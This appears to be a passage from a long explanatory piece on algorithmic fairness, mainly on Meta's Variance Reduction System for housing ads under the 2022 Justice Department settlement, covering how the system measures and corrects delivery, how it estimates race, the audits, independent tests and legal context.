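Ending the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whose errors had disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a choice with biased results. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

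In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Amsterdam announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks can show how often each group's applications contain problems, including applications that neither a caseworker nor a model would have flagged. Smart Check's training data lacked this information. The results would still depend on staff judging every group by the same standard. The city could test this by having a second person review the same files without knowing the applicants' nationality or sex.

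## Meta's housing advertisements: adjusting a running system to a negotiated bound

Amsterdam corrected its training data before the pilot and learned only afterwards that the model's errors had shifted between groups. Meta's system for housing advertisements repeatedly measures the gap while an advertisement is running and adjusts delivery each time.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex, when they chose which Facebook users would see housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department's official summary of the case, records a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum, and Meta's promise to develop what became the Variance Reduction System.

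This system controls who sees an advertisement. Like the methods that move thresholds, it changes a running model's output until a measured gap meets an agreed limit. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues class it as post-processing. Unlike a textbook classifier, it doesn't accept or refuse anyone, and it has no labels against which to measure accuracy.

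### What the limit applies to

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta does not let housing advertisers select by sex, age or zip code. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the landlord's choices and have seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta's algorithms then determine which of these users see the landlord's advertisement. Each display counts as one impression.

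The system compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the advertisement's impressions:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

where the sum runs over the groups. Meta's "variance" is unrelated to the statistical term. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. The system calculates it once for men and women and once for four racial groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other).

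A variance of 10% allows more inequality than it may seem to. If men and women are equally common in the eligible audience, 60% of the impressions can go to women and 40% to men, so men see the advertisement only 0.67 times as often as women. That ratio would fail a four-fifths rule. A variance of 5% gives a ratio of 0.82, which would pass. The measure is weaker still for small groups. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience, an advertisement shown to no Black users can have a variance of exactly 10%.

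The eligible shares also give more weight to people who see more advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the weight as the number of impressions a user received from all advertisers in the past 30 days. Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, says in its first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), that only housing advertisements count. If Guidehouse is right, a group that Meta had shown fewer housing advertisements would have a lower eligible share, and the system would treat part of the old disparity as normal.

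### Correcting one campaign

In this invented example, the system measures delivery of an advertisement for a flat after every 500 impressions. The number is also invented because Meta has not published the real one.

| | Women | Variance, sex | White | Black | Hispanic | Other | Variance, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 50% | | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% | |
| After 500 impressions | 38% | 12% | 50% | 26% | 16% | 8% | 12% |
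| After 1,000 | 46% | 4% | 56% | 21% | 14.5% | 8.5% | 6% |
| After 1,500 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 59% | 18% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 3% |

The first 500 impressions go out without correction. Because the measure covers the whole campaign, the system then has to overcompensate, so women receive 54% of the second batch and 53% of the third.

The correction works through the auction that Meta holds whenever it has space for an advertisement. The winner is the advertisement with the highest total value:

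total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

Suppose the landlord bids $10 per click, a user has a 2% chance of clicking, and the quality score adds $0.05. The total is $0.25, which loses to a rival advertisement's $0.30. Multiplying the bid by 1.25 would make the totals equal. Timmaraju and colleagues use one fixed multiplier for all such increases, chosen to move a housing advertisement to the top about 40% of the time. Another multiplier lowers bids and moves the advertisement to the bottom about 85% of the time.

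A program called the controller decides which bids to raise without receiving the user's sex or race. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the user's past activity and whether each group has had too few or too many impressions so far. Engineers trained it in a simulation by raising bids at random and rewarding it when the extra impressions went to groups that had received too few. The activity summaries correlate somewhat with sex and race, so the controller can learn for which kinds of users a higher bid is likely to reduce the variance. As with classifiers that can't use group membership, a woman whose activity looks like a typical man's may not benefit from a correction in women's favour.

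One controller handles sex and another handles race, and the system raises a bid only if both signal an increase. The first version leaves other bids unchanged, and the second lowers them. During a two-week test on real advertisements, the second version cut the share of advertisements with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The first version cut it by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

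### Estimating race from a name and a place

Facebook users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta holds no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and zip codes:

P(race | surname, zip code) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(zip code | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, but a white American is three times as likely as a Black American to live in a particular zip code. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its relative likelihood of living there gives 0.60 × 1 for Black and 0.40 × 3 for white, so someone with this surname and zip code has a 33% chance of being Black and a 67% chance of being white. Meta assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds 50%, so it counts this person as white.

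Mistakes in inferring race usually make a disparity look smaller than it is. If the method wrongly counts 10% of Black users as white and 10% of white users as Black, regardless of who sees the advertisement, a true variance of 10% between these two groups will appear as 8%. Imana and colleagues cite research in which ignoring such errors understated disparities.

Meta also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. Because it adds fresh noise to each batch, the total error grows only with the square root of the number of batches, so it shrinks as a share of impressions. If the typical error is 10 impressions per batch of 500, it is 2 percentage points after one batch and 0.7 points after nine. The system is therefore least reliable in short campaigns and early in longer ones.

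Guidehouse tested the effects of noise and of the 50% threshold on artificial users and advertisements.

| Threshold for assigning race | Noise | Average variance | Share of advertisements within 5% | Share within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 5.0% | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | Yes | 6.7% | 32.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% | No | 9.3% | 12.9% | 59.5% |

Noise generally makes delivery look less equal than it is, because when the true variance is zero, any error produces a positive number. For one artificial advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs, although its impressions never changed.

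Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% had an even larger effect, cutting the share of advertisements within the 10% limit from 96.0% to 59.5%. Guidehouse accepted 50% because it is standard practice. The artificial data can't show how much a different threshold would change Meta's real results. But because the estimation method can affect whether the bound is met, a bound on estimated race is of little use unless the agreement also specifies that method.

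### Targets and results

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the targets in January 2023. The targets specify what share of advertisements must have a variance within 5% and what share must have one within 10%. The required shares rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table compares them with the results for January to April 2023 and for May to August 2024, the latter taken from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

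| Impressions | Group and limit | Target, April 2023 | Result | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
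| | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and Guidehouse also confirmed compliance for the periods in between. Still, in the summer of 2024 about one in six advertisements with at least 300 impressions exceeded the looser limit for race. The targets do not cap how far these advertisements may exceed it.

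Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and got identical results, which confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the Justice Department had to consent.

Imana and colleagues tested the system without relying on Meta's estimates of race, using audiences of North Carolina voters whose race appears in public records. They placed six advertisements, for products such as hair care, golf and insurance. Each ran in two identical versions, except that one was declared as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on. Without the system, the racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in every case and below 5% in 15.

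The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery of the same advertisements that the system had corrected. This circularity makes those advertisements look close to target, but a separate check makes it less worrying. Black users made up about 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the uploaded lists and 42% of the average delivery.

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta extended the system to American employment and credit advertisements in October 2023. No agreed targets apply to these advertisements. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-care advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as employment or credit, 55% to 60% did, close to the 60% to 65% without a declaration. The test covers only one advertisement, but it suggests the legal targets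 affect how strongly Meta corrects delivery.

### What advertisers pay

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) says that changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on competing bids and other factors. But in the 36 paired tests, the version declared as housing reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more.

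Some of this cost may have causes other than the adjusted bids. Meta also removes data such as users' stated sex and age from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit advertisements, which could raise the cost by making predictions of who will click less accurate. The two versions ran on separate audiences too, where they may have faced different competition.

After the correction, fewer people in each group may see an advertisement, as happened in four of six tests with the hair-care advertisement. The settlement permits this because it limits the groups' shares of impressions but not the total.

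Imana and colleagues then split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most tests this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. The higher cost is therefore avoidable, but this method requires sorting people openly by race and sex, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers that kind of targeting. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budget itself, using the race estimates it already makes, but this would still raise the legal questions about using group membership in individual decisions.

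### Disparities outside the bound

The system is designed to reduce every departure from the makeup of the eligible audience, whether it comes from biased predictions, competing bids or chance. Meta therefore doesn't have to identify the causes, but the system treats the makeup of the eligible audience as fair. If 90% of that audience is white, an advertisement that gives white users 90% of its impressions can have a variance of zero.

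In the North Carolina tests, such a disparity carried through to ad delivery. The researchers uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts. The system then delivered about 58% of the impressions to white users, as designed. A landlord who uploads a list of past customers could pass on a much larger imbalance.

Small campaigns are hard to assess. The targets exclude advertisements with fewer than 300 impressions. If each impression were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the variance would still exceed 5% about 8% of the time at 300 impressions, compared with 0.2% at 1,000. Meta also doesn't estimate race on days when an advertisement's eligible or actual audience has fewer than ten people.

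The eligible shares also come from a sample, usually of about 6,000 users. In its 2024 report, Guidehouse looked for samples of 385 or fewer, where the margin of error reaches the stricter limit of five percentage points. It found some, but too few to change whether Meta met the targets.

An advertisement with a million impressions counts no more towards the targets than one with 1,000, so Meta could meet them without correcting its largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political advertisements as a stand-in for housing ones. Exempting the largest 19% of them, as the 81% target for race would allow, would leave 79% of all impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta does this, and advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than the wider group. But the published results don't separate very large campaigns from medium-sized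 ones.

Impression counts also don't show how many people saw an advertisement. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero.

### Who sets the limit now

The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, which covers the summer of 2024, so it doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting the targets or whether oversight ended on schedule. If oversight did end, Meta can choose its own limits for housing advertisements, as it already does for employment and credit, though the Fair Housing Act still applies.

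A January 2023 post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor predicted that the agreed variances would become a benchmark for other companies and that regulators would pursue similar platforms. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review existing consent judgments that rely on them. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds.

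The order only partly fits the Meta case, because the complaint also alleged that the algorithms used protected characteristics directly. An executive order also cannot amend the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers disparate impact. Private organisations can still negotiate limits through their own lawsuits. Meta's restrictions on how housing advertisers choose their audiences began with a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group.
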